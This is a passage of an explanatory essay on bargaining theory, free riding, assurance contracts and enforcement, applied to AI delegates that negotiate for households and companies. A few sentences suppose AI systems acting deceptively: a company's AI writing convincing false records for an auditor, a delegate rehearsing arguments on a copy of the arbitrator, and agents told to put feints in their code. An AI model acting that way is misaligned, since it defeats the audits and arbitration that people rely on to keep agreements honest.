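Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that one person's valuation carries no information about anyone else's. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, dropped this assumption. If scientists discover that a factory's emissions are dangerous, many residents will start to fear them at the same time. A mediator who has heard from all the other residents can then guess fairly well how the last one feels. Pesendorfer proved that this correlation makes the efficient decision possible in a large enough group, even though every resident has a veto.

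The payments in Pesendorfer's basic scheme are strange, though, because a resident who reports harm gets money only if every other resident reports harm too. Suppose a town has 100 residents, and a plant is worth $50 to each resident but would cost each person it harms $100. Any number of harmed residents from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the plant should run if it harms at most 50. A resident who reports harm receives $1,275 if all 100 do so and nothing otherwise. This discourages false claims because an unharmed resident thinks it 100 times less likely than a harmed one does that all the others will report harm.

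But when all 100 report harm, the plant stays shut. The harmed residents are compensated for a plant that never opens, and they get nothing when it does run next to their homes. The bet is fair on average, so Pesendorfer's residents, who care only about averages, accept it, but someone with weak lungs might not. With the plant shut, the mediator would also have to find $127,500 without any revenue from it. If the plant's revenue has to cover every payment, Pesendorfer finds that the probability of going ahead in a large group stays above zero, which is better than in the independent case but well short of efficiency.

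Neeman (2004) showed that such schemes can extract everything people privately know only if people's beliefs reveal their preferences, which may not be true. If two owners expect the same of their neighbours but have different minimums, no bet about the neighbours can tell them apart.

Lehrer and Neeman examined groups in which people's valuations resemble those of their neighbours but carry little information about the group as a whole. If the procedure ignores people's identities, voluntary bargaining again fails completely as the group grows. They considered this restriction reasonable partly because tracking each person's relation to everyone else would take too much work. AI delegates could greatly reduce that work, so here faster computation might weaken one of the theorem's assumptions as well as speed up the negotiation. Tracking these relations would, however, mean asking people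 what they believe about each of their neighbours and paying them according to their answers.

### Bargaining over many things at once

Real negotiations are rarely about a single price. In *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016) imagine that Alice has four rugs that Bob might buy. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to Alice and 2 or 10 to Bob. Both know that each of the four combinations occurs exactly once, but not which rug has which combination. Bob values three of the rugs more than Alice does, so those three should be sold. Together they are worth 8 to Alice and 22 to Bob, so the total gain is 14.

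If the two haggle over each rug separately, they never reach a fully efficient result, because Alice holds out for a high price on rugs that Bob may value at only 2. If they can name prices for whole packages, every equilibrium is efficient. Both know there is 14 to share, so Alice can demand her share, and misdescribing the rugs would only reduce the total. Jackson and colleagues think this may explain why strikes are so rare. Between 1948 and 2005, the United States never lost more than half of one per cent of working days to strikes in any year, although unions and employers hide a lot from each other.

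This seems to be the most encouraging theoretical result for AI delegates, which could price thousands of packages without getting tired. But the two sides must know the total gain at least approximately, and adding a second issue may not be enough. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) found in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that fully efficient bargaining remains impossible if one party owns two assets that are worth more together, but can become possible if each party owns one. Both papers also concern only two parties. They apply to a town's coalition bargaining with a factory, but the residents would still have to agree on what each of them gets.

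A group might get further by treating many decisions as one. Suppose 100 homeowners face 100 different projects, each worth 12 per owner, and a separate coin toss sets each owner's minimum for each project at either 5 or 15. They could agree in advance to accept 12 every time. An owner loses overall only if their minimum is 15 for more than 70 of the projects, and the chance of that is below one in 10,000, so nearly everybody would sign. But this requires the tosses to be independent, and in practice a family whose child has asthma would have a high minimum for every project that brings trucks. The families that most need a veto would have good reason to refuse the package, because they would expect to lose from it.

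### Deciding without everyone's consent

The obstacle largely disappears if the group can overrule some of its members. Suppose 100 owners vote on a flat price of 12, and the sale goes ahead if at least 30 vote yes. Owners whose minimum is 5 vote yes, those whose minimum is 15 vote no, and nobody gains by lying. With these numbers, the project is worth doing exactly when at least 30 owners have the low minimum, so the rule always leads to the efficient choice without outside money. The only thing lost is consent, since as many as 70 owners could be forced to sell for 3 less than their minimum.

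An ordinary majority rule would approve the sale only 46% of the time, because about half the owners oppose it. Majorities can also reject changes that would benefit them. Lehrer and Neeman describe work by the economists Fernandez and Rodrik showing that people may vote against a worthwhile reform when they don't know which of them will gain.

Neeman proposes a legal right between a right to clean air and a right to pollute. Residents could insist that the factory run at no more than some fraction of full output. They would then be partly sellers, who want to exaggerate the harm, and partly buyers, who want to play it down, and at the right fraction these incentives balance. In Neeman's example with 15 residents, the fraction has to lie between 0.531 and 0.538, and a small change in how harm and profit respond to output leaves no fraction that works. An arbitrator can then impose a decision.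 Neeman shows that, under some restrictive assumptions, the residents need no coercion and the coercion needed for the factory shrinks exponentially as the town grows.

Whether this is painless depends on who set the fraction. In a large town, Neeman's formula puts it close to full output if pollution is likely to be worthwhile, and close to zero if it isn't. Lawmakers then make almost the whole decision before bargaining starts, so they need to know roughly how much the residents mind. Delegates could help them find out, but the choice would still be political, and a resident with weak lungs might no longer be able to block the pollution or demand payment for allowing it.

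### Imperfect players, reputation and proof

When Forethought's sketches of AI mediators appeared on a forum, readers debated how seriously to take the two-party theorem. One argued that since no design can avoid losing some good deals, a mediator might as well make honesty each party's best strategy and accept the loss. A co-author of the sketches replied that the theorems assume perfectly rational players. Real players may be unable to work out the most profitable lie, which could leave room for a better design, though the co-author acknowledged that this might not work. Another participant pointed to reputation and repeated dealings but cited no theorem.

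Limited rationality seems unlikely to prevent exaggeration, because a capable delegate would be good at working out how much to exaggerate. In the £0-to-£100 game, for example, the seller's best request is two-thirds of their valuation plus £25. Reputation looks more promising where the same parties meet often, as when a household quotes prices to trucks every day, but a homeowner sells only once. The company behind the homeowner's delegate takes part in millions of negotiations and could build a reputation for honest delegates, but an owner with a minimum of 5 would then get a better price by switching to a competitor whose delegates exaggerate.

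The readers also disagreed about claims that the losses are small in practice. One objected that a paper arguing this allowed only a few possible valuations, whereas real people's valuations can take any number of values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's exception shows that this restriction matters for two parties. It isn't enough to make deals work in large groups, since the homeowners' deal fails even with only two possible minimums.

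All of these results assume that valuations can't be checked, so a more direct solution would be to make them checkable. If owners who need 15 could prove it, the developer would pay them 15 and everyone else slightly more than 5, and the project would go ahead almost whenever it was worth doing. Owners with the low minimum wouldn't have to disclose anything, because the developer would infer it from their silence. They would lose the extra money they got from secrecy, and so would anyone who needed 15 but didn't want a machine to inspect their private life.

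Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that a hospital has recorded a child's asthma, or that a delegate calculated its request correctly from its stored profile of the principal, but it couldn't show that the profile is true. A principal who expects their delegate to disclose its profile has an incentive to exaggerate to the delegate, months in advance, how much they love the house.

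A delegate that inferred preferences from behaviour would be harder to fool, since it might notice its principal browsing cheaper homes elsewhere. People might agree to use one before any developer appeared, because nobody would yet know their own minimum, and the project is worth 2 more per owner than the average minimum. Once the developer arrived, though, an owner with a minimum of 5 would want to stop the delegate from revealing it, and individual control would let them do so.

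## Why parties may gain by staying out of an agreement

Some people may do better by not signing an agreement, even if everyone knows what the deal is worth to everyone else and nobody can break it after signing.

For example, a flood wall might cost 58 and be worth 30 to each of six households, so building it would create a total gain of 180 − 58 = 122. No household would build it alone, but any two would. They would pay 29 each and gain 1 each, while the other four would each get a benefit of 30 without paying.

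Coase's argument assumes that all the affected parties bargain. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that if bargaining is voluntary, people can choose whether to take part. They therefore split the process into two stages. Each person first decides independently whether to participate. The participants then bargain as Coase imagined and reach the best deal for themselves, while those who stayed out owe nothing.

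In a simple model of a public good, Dixit and Olson found that the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient. In the example of the six households, if exactly two turn up, they build the wall, and neither regrets coming because the wall needed them both. The other four benefit without helping. This outcome is efficient, and it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. But nothing determines which two households turn up, and everyone would rather be one of the four who stay away. If all six reason in the same way and leave the choice to chance, each turns up with a probability of about 2.5%, and they build the wall less than 1% of the time. Nobody turning up is also an equilibrium, since one household can't build the wall alone. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, notes that when people in Dixit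 and Olson's model leave the choice to chance, an efficient outcome becomes less likely as the group grows.

Dixit and Olson also found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. Suppose that attending the meeting costs each household 2. If only two come, each now loses 1 overall and would be better off at home. If three come, each pays about 19 for the wall and is still well ahead, but any one of them would have done better by staying at home, because the other two would already have spent their 2 and would build the wall anyway. Staying at home is now the best choice whatever the others do, so nobody builds the wall, and the households lose a gain of 122 because of meeting costs of 4.

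AI delegates could make the meeting cost almost nothing, which would restore the efficient equilibrium. The delegates would still have to work out which two households pay for the other four.

### How large a pact holds together

The 100 people from the earlier example, who each gain 3 by acting and lose 0.1 whenever somebody else acts, face a similar choice.

Suppose 99 of 100 people have signed a binding pact to abstain. The last person gets 0 by signing and 3 by staying out. The others could threaten to cancel the pact unless everyone joins, but carrying out the threat would lower each signer's payoff from −0.1 to −6.9, the payoff when everyone acts. Their faithful delegates would advise against carrying it out, and the last person's delegate can predict that advice.

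The same temptation exists in smaller pacts. A member who leaves always gains 3 if the rest carry on, so the temptation depends on whether they would. In a pact of *k* people, each member loses 3 by abstaining and spares the other members a total loss of 0.1(*k* − 1). That total exceeds 3 only if *k* is at least 32.

| People in the pact | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Share of the possible gain |
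|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −6.9 | 0% |
| 32 | −6.8 | −3.7 | 32% |
| 60 | −4.0 | −0.9 | 60% |
| 80 | −2.0 | 1.1 | 80% |
| 99 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | – | 100% |

A pact of 32 is stable. If one member leaves, the remaining 31 would each get −6.9 by abstaining, the same as with no pact, so they have no reason to continue. The person who left then drops from −6.8 to −6.9. No outsider wants to join, because joining would take them from −3.7 to −6.7. Any larger pact loses members until it reaches 32.

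Binding agreements and free negotiation secure about a third of what full agreement would bring, and only if 32 people volunteer for the worse role. If all 100 delegates instead decide at random with the same odds, each joins with a probability of about 1.5%, so one or two join on average and the pact almost never forms. The pact is as fragile as the flood wall, because if joining costs slightly more than 0.1, staying out is best whatever anyone else does.

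Members gain 0.1 from the pact of 32 and outsiders gain 3.2, so each delegate has a strong reason to declare early that its principal won't join. *Not it* examined such declarations in an experiment. In theory, people who can publicly opt out should rush to do so first, leaving the cost to those still undecided. The subjects behaved more like this when free riders had a relatively large advantage over members. Software could finish such a race before any principal knew it had started. Duvenaud's AI diplomats similarly race to commit first.

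### Refusing a partial deal and starting again

*Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) offers a way to make the threat to cancel credible. In its example, three people each have one unit of money, and every unit contributed to a common project is worth 0.6 to each of them. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.8. If one stays out, the two contributors get 1.2 each and the outsider gets 2.2.

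But the total is then 4.6 instead of 5.4, so all three could still gain by renegotiating. If they split the extra 0.8 equally, the outsider ends up with about 2.47 and the two contributors with about 1.47 each. The contributors can foresee this. Since 1.47 is less than 1.8, they do better by refusing to sign a two-person deal and starting again with all three, so the outsider gains nothing by staying out.

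Okada proves that this reasoning supports an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately, if the chance of the talks ending for good after each round is small enough. Cancelling now only delays an agreement.

How high a risk of the talks ending is worth taking depends heavily on the size of the group. With three people, the two contributors should refuse a partial deal even if there is a 50% chance that the talks will end. If 99 of 100 people signed without the last one, they would get −0.1 each, or about −0.03 if they later paid the last person to abstain and shared the gain equally. Refusing the partial deal would give them each 0 if the talks resumed but −6.9 if they didn't. Refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of the talks ending is below about 0.5%, because the hundredth signature is worth little to the other 99.

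AI delegates might meet that condition, because little can go wrong during a round of talks that takes a second. In Okada's model, though, nobody takes the harmful action until the talks are over, while real companies and governments keep acting as they negotiate. Okada also sets aside the equilibrium in which nobody ever joins the talks.

A second result, from Okada, is that under certain conditions a partial coalition keeps growing until it includes everyone, unless the talks end first. The pact of 32 could grow in this way because one more person's abstention is worth 3.2 to the members and costs that person 3, so both sides gain at any price between the two. This could eventually bring in all 100 people, but the early members would be paying the latecomers, which gives people a good reason to delay joining.

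### Companies that replace too many workers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies a case in which layoffs cause the harm. A company that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers it lays off have less to spend on the products of that company and its rivals.

Their model has *N* identical companies. Replacing one worker saves *s*, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate, and a number *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Laid-off workers recover part of their income through new jobs or benefits. Of the income they don't recover, they would have spent a fraction in this sector, so each layoff costs the sector *ℓ* in sales. The companies share that loss equally, which means that the company responsible bears only *ℓ*/*N*. It therefore automates a share

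(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

of its jobs, whatever its rivals do. The share that would give all the companies together the highest profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, so *s* = 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so *ℓ* = 0.35. Let *k* = 1. With very many companies, each replaces 70% of its workers, although their profits would be highest if each replaced 35%. At 70%, they earn no more than if none had automated, because lost sales and the cost of introducing the AI use up the entire saving. At 35%, each company's profit would be higher by about 6% of its original wage bill, and half as many people would lose their jobs.

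These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how laid-off workers fare. If they moved into better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase spending, and companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. They measure welfare in money, which they acknowledge understates consumers' gains when more productive AI lowers prices.

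They then consider giving every worker an AI agent that bargains with the employer. If the agents win a severance payment of 0.2 for each layoff, replacing a worker saves only 0.5, so automation falls from 70% to 50%. The payments also give laid-off workers more to spend. But the bargain still leaves out the owners of rival companies. With ten companies, a layoff costs the sector 0.35 in sales, and the nine rivals bear 0.315 of that. Workers at those rivals can't object on their owners' behalf, since they keep their jobs and wages and have no claim against the company that made the layoff.

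A severance payment of 0.35 would reduce automation to 35%, but a worker's delegate has no reason to aim for that figure because it is trying to recover its principal's own loss, which is 0.7 here. A company that had to pay that much would automate nothing. If the company may dismiss people freely, the delegate may have little to offer except a pay cut. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that if wages fell close to the cost of the AI, companies would lose their reason to automate, but workers would have very little left to spend. The delegates can change how many people lose their jobs, but they negotiate over their principals' own losses, which are the wrong harm to base an agreement on.

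The owners could instead bargain with one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that if *M* of the *N* companies form a pact to maximize their combined profit, each member automates (*s* − *Mℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, so only a pact that includes every company reaches the joint optimum. With the same numbers, if half the companies form a pact, each member automates 52.5% of its jobs and each outsider stays at 70%. The average is 61.25%, only a quarter of the way from 70% to the joint optimum of 35%. The outsiders also gain twice as much from the pact as its members do.

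The paper gives four reasons why a pact of all the companies won't form:

- A member gains by breaking its promise.
- Each company's contribution to the harm is too small to justify a negotiation.
- Rivals can't see how much a company has automated.
- Automation is hard to undo, so punishment comes too late.

Delegates with binding, verifiable contracts would overcome most of these obstacles. A large enough penalty makes breaking the pact unprofitable, an auditor can inspect what rivals can't see, and punishing past automation matters less if nobody has a reason to exceed the limit. When negotiation costs little, even small stakes are worth discussing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that incentives are the fundamental obstacle, and that they would remain one even if negotiation cost nothing. This is true of promises that nobody can enforce, but a binding contract changes the incentives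 of everyone who signs it.

It doesn't give companies a reason to sign, though. If each company decides separately whether to join, no pact of more than three is stable, however many companies there are. This follows from the paper's formulas but isn't spelled out in the paper. In suitable units, each member of a pact of *M* companies gains (*M* − 1)²/2 compared with having no pact. If one leaves, the others relax their limit slightly but continue, and the company that left gains (*M* − 1)(*M* − 2). In a pact of four, a company therefore gains 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, while in a pact of three it gains 2 either way. In a sector of 100 companies, a pact of three would reduce its members' automation only from about 69.7% to 69.0%.

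The 100 people did better because their choice was all or nothing. The pact of 32 would collapse if any member left, so every member had a reason to stay. Members have much less reason to stay in a pact that only weakens when someone leaves.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes rivals. With very many companies, the tax would be 0.35 per job, and automation would fall to 35% without any company having to join an agreement. The tax authority could also demand the records that rivals can't see. Dixit and Olson likewise outlined a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

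### Contracts that need enough signatures

People might avoid coercion by using an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign, to make a large pact as fragile as the pact of 32. If the contract requires 80 signatures and exactly 80 of the 100 people have signed, any one of them could cancel it by withdrawing, which would send everyone back to −6.9. Nobody leaves, so the group captures 80% of the possible gain. If the contract requires all 100 signatures, nobody can free ride.

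Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to explain what can still go wrong. If the mayor announces that work will start only if every resident agrees to help, then everyone helping is an equilibrium, but so is everyone staying at home. A resident who expects others to stay away won't bother walking to the town hall, so if everyone expects this, everyone stays at home.

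Tabarrok's solution is to pay people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose an entrepreneur offers the 100 people a contract that needs all their signatures. If it succeeds, each person abstains and pays the entrepreneur 0.5. If it fails, each person who signed receives 1. When the other 99 sign, a person who signs ends up with −0.5 and one who refuses ends up with −6.9. When somebody else refuses, signing earns a person an extra 1. Signing is therefore better in both cases, and the entrepreneur collects 50 without paying anything out. If the contract requires fewer signatures than there are people, some will still free-ride, but Tabarrok shows that enough people sign for it to succeed in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random.

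Cason and Zubrickas tested contracts of this kind experimentally and found that they increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017).

The threat to cancel is harder to maintain than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose 99 people sign and one refuses. The contract fails, but the 99 would still gain by abstaining together. The entrepreneur owes them 99 and would gladly replace the contract with a smaller one. If the last person expects this, refusing yields 3 again. So the signatories must also bind themselves not to make a smaller contract later. Delegates may make such a promise more convincingly than people can, but once someone has refused, the other 99 principals would all want to release their delegates from it. If the promise holds, a single mistake or stubborn person leaves everyone at −6.9.

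Dominant assurance contracts are also less likely to succeed when people's valuations are hidden. Tabarrok considers a case in which each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and only that person knows it. Even if the public good costs nothing to produce, the contract that maximizes the entrepreneur's profit succeeds only about half the time. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The post suggests that advanced AI might find this easier, partly by predicting people's preferences better. A well-designed contract has a much better chance in the 100-person case, where everyone loses the same known amount, than on a street where one child has asthma.

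A group could also choose its own threshold instead of leaving it to an entrepreneur. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, study groups that set a minimum number of participants before anyone decides whether to join. Delegates could easily run a vote on the threshold, but a principal who ignores the vote can still stay out of the agreement.

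### How people behave when they can stay out

People in laboratories cooperate more than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play the two-stage game. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but the option to stay out did less damage than the theory implies, particularly with more players. This is encouraging, since the theory predicts the worst outcomes for larger groups. Letting people talk before they decided didn't seem to help much, so a delegate's fluency in conversation is unlikely to make the difference.

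The result may not carry over to delegates. If people join out of decency or a dislike of exploiting others, a delegate could respect those motives, but only if it had learned that its principal had them. A delegate that looked only at payoffs would find that its principal could gain 3 by staying out. It might also explain this to a principal who would otherwise have signed without thinking.

The way a group reaches its terms seems to matter too. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that coalitions didn't gain members by asking less of each one. Groups did substantially better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. More people joined, and members contributed more. Delegates could copy this procedure with little effort, and nobody would have to accept a larger burden than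 they had proposed.

### Keeping outsiders from the benefits

Free riding is possible only when outsiders can benefit from what the members pay for. If a bridge has a gate, the builders can turn away anyone who didn't contribute. Tabarrok shows that signing is then everyone's best choice, however many signatures the contract needs.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example in which a gate isn't enough. Two families share an island without electricity. They can buy a high-quality cable, which costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, or a low-quality one, which costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the high-quality cable together and split the gain equally, each is 8 better off.

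If one family refuses to contribute, the other can buy a cable alone and keep the first family off it, but it would rather sell access. If they split the value of that access equally, the buyer gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the worse one. So it buys the worse cable and sells access for 10. The family that refused gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating. The threat of exclusion failed because the buyer would have lost the payment for access by carrying it out.

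Paltseva and Ellingsen later reach a more favourable result for two parties in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. They model contract negotiations and find that, in the equilibria they consider plausible, two players always reach an efficient outcome, even if taking part is voluntary. With more than two players, there are cases in which every such equilibrium is inefficient. The two papers reach different results for pairs because their models of negotiation differ, but in both models larger groups can fail.

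In the 100-person example, members can't keep the benefits of their agreement from outsiders. When a member refrains from the action, each outsider also avoids the 0.1 loss it would have caused. Similarly, rival companies can't stop a competitor from selling to workers who still have wages. Members could refuse to deal with outsiders on other matters, and joining would be worthwhile if this boycott left each outsider worse off by more than 3. But members would have to accept losing that business, and outsiders might reasonably doubt that joining was voluntary.

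Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest changing who owns the right to act. People can free-ride on one another's agreements when each of them owns the right to do as they please. If the 100 people jointly held the right to take the harmful action, someone who skipped the negotiation would have no permission to act, so they would gain nothing by skipping it. Companies would likewise gain nothing by staying out if they needed a permit from a common body before replacing workers. The group would need the power to refuse permission to people who had never agreed to its rules, and it would have to acquire that power before the bargaining began.

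## What would make agreements between AI delegates binding

Even if all 100 people sign a pact to abstain, each could still gain 3 by breaking it. Someone therefore has to check whether each party complied, judge what the agreement required, and penalize anyone who fell short.

These three tasks can fail separately. Suppose a town's residents let a factory emit up to a fixed amount each year. A sensor in the chimney could measure the emissions perfectly, and the two sides could still disagree about whether the limit covers a backup generator that ran during a power cut. If an arbitrator rules that it does, the residents still need a way to collect the compensation they are owed.

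Mistakes in observing or judging also make the consequence harder to set. If an auditor catches every breach of the pact, any penalty above 3 is enough. If the auditor catches only 25% of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 12. If the auditor also wrongly accuses 5% of honest members, complying lowers a member's chance of being penalized by only 20 percentage points, from 25% to 5%, so the penalty has to exceed 15. Honest members then lose an average of more than 0.75 each to false accusations.

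### Observing what a party did

Observation is easiest when the work produces proof that it was done. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent hires another to perform a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment. The agents have to trust the program and the blockchain, but not each other. However, a smart contract can get data about a street or a chimney only from sensors, which the factory may own.

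*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that blocks breaches rather than detecting them afterward. Both parties sign a formal contract, and a checkpoint called an Airlock carries out an action only if it receives a proof that the action is within the contract's terms. The check doesn't depend on an agent's reasoning, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. The system suits routine operations such as payments, bookings and access to documents. However, both sides must trust a third party to run the Airlock, and it can't block actions taken outside it, such as a factory owner opening a valve by hand.

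Forethought's confidential AI auditor could cover more of what people bargain over, including automation decisions that rival companies can't see. But its audits can only be as reliable as the records it receives. A company that knows an auditor will read all its records has a reason to keep some things off the record, or to have its own AI write convincing false entries.

### Judging what the agreement required

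If the parties write their agreement as code, they do most of the judging in advance. This works well for a truck that either enters a street or doesn't, but badly for the backup generator, unless somebody thought of power cuts when drafting the contract. The parties can leave such cases for later if they write the agreement in ordinary language, but then they need a judge.

Escrow needs someone to judge whether the work succeeded. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which a user might hire an agent to convert $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of 50 cents, payable on success. The user and the agent both sign the terms, and every later step refers to the signed version, so neither can change them afterwards. The fee stays in escrow until an evaluator or arbiter rules on the outcome.

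For expensive agreements, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and a cancellation period beforehand. It notes that parties could contest or unwind a bad deal "only at human speed". That speed is tolerable for a factory, but on the street with 40 households, ten trucks a day would produce 400 small agreements. If 1% of them were disputed, somebody would have to settle four disputes a day, each over pennies.

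AI arbitrators could settle disputes between delegates cheaply, although, as Forethought acknowledges, nobody can yet fully verify that an arbitrator is neutral. This problem would be worse if the arbitrator, the auditor and a delegate all ran on the same model, because the delegate could test its arguments on a copy of itself to find out which would persuade the arbitrator.

### Imposing a consequence

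Escrow has a big advantage here because the party has already handed over the money. But the deposit has to cover the whole penalty. With the error-prone auditor, each of the 100 people would have to deposit more than 15 to secure a promise they would gain only 3 by breaking, and anyone who didn't have that much couldn't join.

Reputation requires no deposit, since the penalty is the loss of future deals. If a cheat loses 0.1 a week because other delegates refuse to deal with it, the gain of 3 is gone after 30 weeks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that this works only if agents have persistent identities. Otherwise, the cheat can return the next day under a new name. The proofs of identity that would keep fake residents out of a town's coalition could also prevent this.

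If an AI delegate breaks an agreement, a court can fine its principal, provided that the law treats the delegate's signature as the principal's own and the other side can find out who the principal is. *The Agent Economy* argues that courts are of little use against AI agents, because nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and the worst consequence it faces is termination. That may be true of an agent without a principal. Krier, whose proposal falls back on the courts, wants the state to stop acting as a central planner but remain a "framework guarantor".

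### Programs that read each other

AI delegates are software, so they can make a kind of commitment that people can't easily make. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

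*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other text, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

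The 100 people could do the same with a program that abstains if all 100 programs are identical and acts otherwise. Everyone would get 0 if they all submitted it, and anyone who submitted a different program would get −6.9. Unlike the earlier threat to cancel a pact, the threat to act is credible, because the principals have already submitted their programs and cannot relent later. But one stray character in one program would leave everybody at −6.9.

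Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program for two players. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates what the opponent would do against it and does the same. Two such programs always cooperate, because each simulates the other simulating it until one of the simulations (after about 20 levels, on average) cooperates unconditionally. Against a program that always defects, it defects 95% of the time, so the defector gets an average of only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. The two programs don't have to match word for word. The method doesn't generally work for three or more players, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends it to larger groups.

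Reading an unfamiliar program is harder than comparing two texts. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. AI models have since become much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time. Agents told to deceive put feints in their code but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Newer models would probably read code more accurately, but an error rate anywhere near 12% would be far too high for a valuable contract.

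A delegate that runs on a neural network can't simply publish its code, because nobody can read its intentions from the network's weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by having the model write a short program that plays for it. But someone still has to guarantee that the published program is the one that determines the delegate's moves. As Tennenholtz noted, the computer that runs the programs doesn't necessarily have the authority to carry out the moves they select.

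Binding agreements are also in some tension with individual control. If principals can stop their delegates at any time, a delegate's program proves little about what its principal will do. Escrow works better here because principals can still stop their delegates but lose their deposits if they break the agreement.

### Why commitment doesn't settle the terms

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies commitment devices in general, whether programs, contracts or people. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer or go without one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than the other options, so both can hire one and reach a cooperative settlement.

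They then proved that in any two-person game with a finite number of choices, a suitable set of voluntary devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could still get if the other did everything possible to lower their payoff. The result extends to larger groups.

That includes many bad outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimum is 1. Suppose Ann's program cooperates 40% of the time if Ben's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. Ben gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. Ann gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If Ben's program cooperates only with that exact program, neither can gain by switching programs. The arrangement is as stable as equal cooperation, even though it favors Ann and the total payoff is 5.4 instead of 6.

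An agreement among the 100 people could be even more unfair. If their contract can also require payments, it could make everyone abstain and have 99 of them pay 6.8 each to the hundredth, who would collect 673.2. Each of the 99 would end at −6.8, slightly better than the −6.9 they would get if the deal collapsed. With perfect enforcement, people could trust this contract as much as one that left everyone at 0, so commitment devices don't determine which contract they sign.

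Kalai and colleagues compare choosing a commitment device to visiting an estate agent's office that has a very large number of contracts, where a sale happens only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that the parties would usually settle on the same contract through ordinary conversation. They also suggest offering only devices that lead to efficient or "fair" outcomes, but then whoever designs the devices decides much of the outcome. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, instead has every agent propose its own contract or mediator.

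Commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Their model avoids this by making each side's commitment device respond to the other side's device instead of the other side's final action. Something like the newspaper printing the advertisements therefore has to reject those that don't produce a definite price.

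Most of this work assumes that the parties know what each outcome is worth to the others, which the developer and the homeowners don't. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. For example, a homeowner's delegate might disclose a minimum price of 5 only to a developer's program that had committed to paying 10. The paper gives conditions under which such devices make full efficiency possible. But disclosure helps only if the developer can believe the number, so the homeowners still have to prove their minimum prices.

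### An experiment with enforceable contracts

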